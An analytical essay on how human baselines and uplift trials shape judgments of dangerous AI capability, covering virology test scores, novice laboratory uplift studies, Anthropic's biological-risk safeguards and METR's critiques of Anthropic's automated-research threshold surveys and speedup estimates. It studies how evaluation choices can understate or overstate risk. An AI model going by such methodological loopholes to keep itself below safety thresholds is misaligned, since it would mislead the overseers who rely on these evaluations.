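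The virologists' average score of 22.1% doesn't measure how often they succeed at their work. The test's developers wanted questions whose answers people couldn't find online, and in a laboratory a virologist can also try a solution, look at the result, ask a colleague and try again. Some answers in the key may be debatable too, since they come from individual experience and another laboratory may work differently. But faulty answers can't explain the whole result, because o3 matched the key about twice as often as the virologists did.

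The result does show that o3 could answer many practical questions that individual specialists couldn't. Even if the baseline had a large error and the virologists had scored 40%, o3 would still have been ahead. However, o3 got 56% of the questions wrong, and a novice is less able than a specialist to recognise bad advice.

AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* concluded from these scores that AI systems "risk turning amateurs into capable threat actors". When Anthropic decided on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it also had a more direct measure, a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the model. *AI and Biological Risk* reports that people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Anthropic had set its danger level at five times the control group's score. It considered the risk acceptable but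 couldn't rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, so it applied them.

### Novices in a laboratory

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether AI makes novices capable. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) used problems that people could solve on a computer, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts who used the internet but not AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

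*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial in a real laboratory, where 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represented a longer biological procedure. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Participants got safety training but no instruction in the techniques. They could read online forums but not post questions.

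Only 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (about five) completed the procedure. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers concluded that mid-2025 models didn't substantially increase novices' ability to complete the work, though they may have helped a little. They cautioned that this could change as models and their interfaces improve. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. The trial is good evidence against AI Frontiers' conclusion for mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about models released more than a year later.

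### Why good answers may not be enough

A test question describes the problem clearly to the AI, but a novice whose experiment is going wrong may not notice the problem or know which details to mention. Even on the computer tasks, Zhang found that AI systems working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the AI could offer. In a laboratory, novices also have to carry out the advice by hand.

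In a long procedure, small gains from AI at each step can add up to a large one, but a single step that AI doesn't help with can limit overall success. Suppose a procedure has five independent steps and a novice has a 60% chance of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all five is 7.8%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the overall chance more than doubles to 16.8%. But if one step depends on manual skill and stays at 20%, the novice can't complete the procedure more than 20% of the time, however good the AI's advice on the other four.

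To decide whether a model has crossed the novice threshold, a developer therefore needs to know how much more novices can do with it. A model that answers virology questions less accurately than a virologist could still cross the threshold by explaining the basics well, while a more accurate model could fall short if novices can't use its answers.

Testing the threshold for new weapons requires a different experiment, which would measure whether AI helps a well-funded team with recent PhD graduates as much as a leading specialist would. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to this than a trial with novices, but it compares AI with the average virologist, a much weaker standard than the world's leading specialists.

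### Sixteen researchers and an imagined colleague

The evidence on automated research was weaker still. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the tests the company used to show that they couldn't do AI research by themselves. In February, it determined, mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully replace an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that reaching this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

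The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that this answer covers everything from 0% to 50%. All 16 respondents would have given the same answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%.

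Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. But Anthropic had singled out people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up was much more likely to lower the apparent risk than to raise it.

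One of the five participants never answered the question directly, but Anthropic's February risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) pointed out that this counted a missing response as a negative one, and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR also thought the survey's wording might have influenced participants, because it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

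METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. The model's results in METR's own tests suggested that it couldn't automate research, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had done so in a dangerous field. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

Even a better survey would have compared Opus 4.6 with an imagined colleague, because no entry-level researcher attempted the same work under matched conditions. METR also argued that asking whether AI could replace researchers was too narrow a test. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, research could speed up dramatically before AI fully replaced anyone.

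### Has the pace of research doubled?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applied the updated research threshold. The company said the pace of progress hadn't doubled, but SiliconANGLE quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

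The estimated speedups were very close to the threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, which METR read, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

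Doubling the pace of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together have the same effect in a normal year as multiplying computing power by nine, so at double the pace the yearly factor would be 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the pace is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as fast at their own work, but most of METR's team thought the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before.

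The baseline for this threshold is how fast people made progress before AI contributed much, and Anthropic can't easily measure that again. In METR's main analysis, an index combining many benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, the later speedup would look larger than it was.

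Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Cotra's view is more definite than METR's review, but it draws on the October assessment, while the review covered the July models.

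### Which mistakes are cautious?

A baseline that understates human ability makes an AI look better by comparison. This can lead a developer testing for dangerous capabilities to add safeguards that the model doesn't need. It can also lead a buyer testing an AI for deployment to trust one that is worse than the people it would replace.

The virology scores can illustrate both. Suppose virologists with colleagues and more time would have scored 50%.

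| Human baseline | o3's 43.8% | If the question is danger | If the question is whether to rely on its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.1%, individual virologists | ahead | Add safeguards | Rely on it |
| 50%, virologists with more help (hypothetical) | behind | No added safeguards | Don't rely on it |

The cautious choice is to use the lower baseline when judging whether a model is dangerous and the higher one when judging whether its advice is reliable. A company could therefore reasonably decide that a model is too capable to release without safeguards but not reliable enough to advise a laboratory unsupervised.

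In uplift trials, the direction of the error depends on which group underperforms. If the control group is too weak, the model looks more dangerous. Anthropic's control group scored 25%, and people with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times that, or about 63%. If the control group had scored 12.5%, the same 63% would have been just over five times as high, enough to reach the danger level. A control group that is too strong can make the danger level impossible to reach. *AI and Biological Risk* points out that five times 25% is 125%, so the scale must have gone above 100% for the threshold to make sense.

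Participants who use the AI badly cause the opposite error, making the model seem less helpful than it could be. A determined attacker might practise for months or work with someone who is good at using AI. A cautious trial would therefore train the AI group to use the model well and make sure the control group is no weaker than the people it represents.

For the research threshold, overestimating human ability would be the dangerous mistake. If the 16 researchers pictured an entry-level colleague who rarely made errors, they would have underestimated how close Opus 4.6 was to replacing a real one. Anthropic's rule for measuring a doubled pace is also strict, because progress has to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI. If those rates were 10 and 12 points a year on some index, the threshold would be 24 points a year rather than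 20.

Choosing the cautious baseline can lead to filters that stop would-be attackers and also obstruct legitimate biologists. But developers have a commercial incentive to err in the other direction, because a weak human baseline makes a product more attractive to customers and a strong one helps keep a model below a safety threshold.
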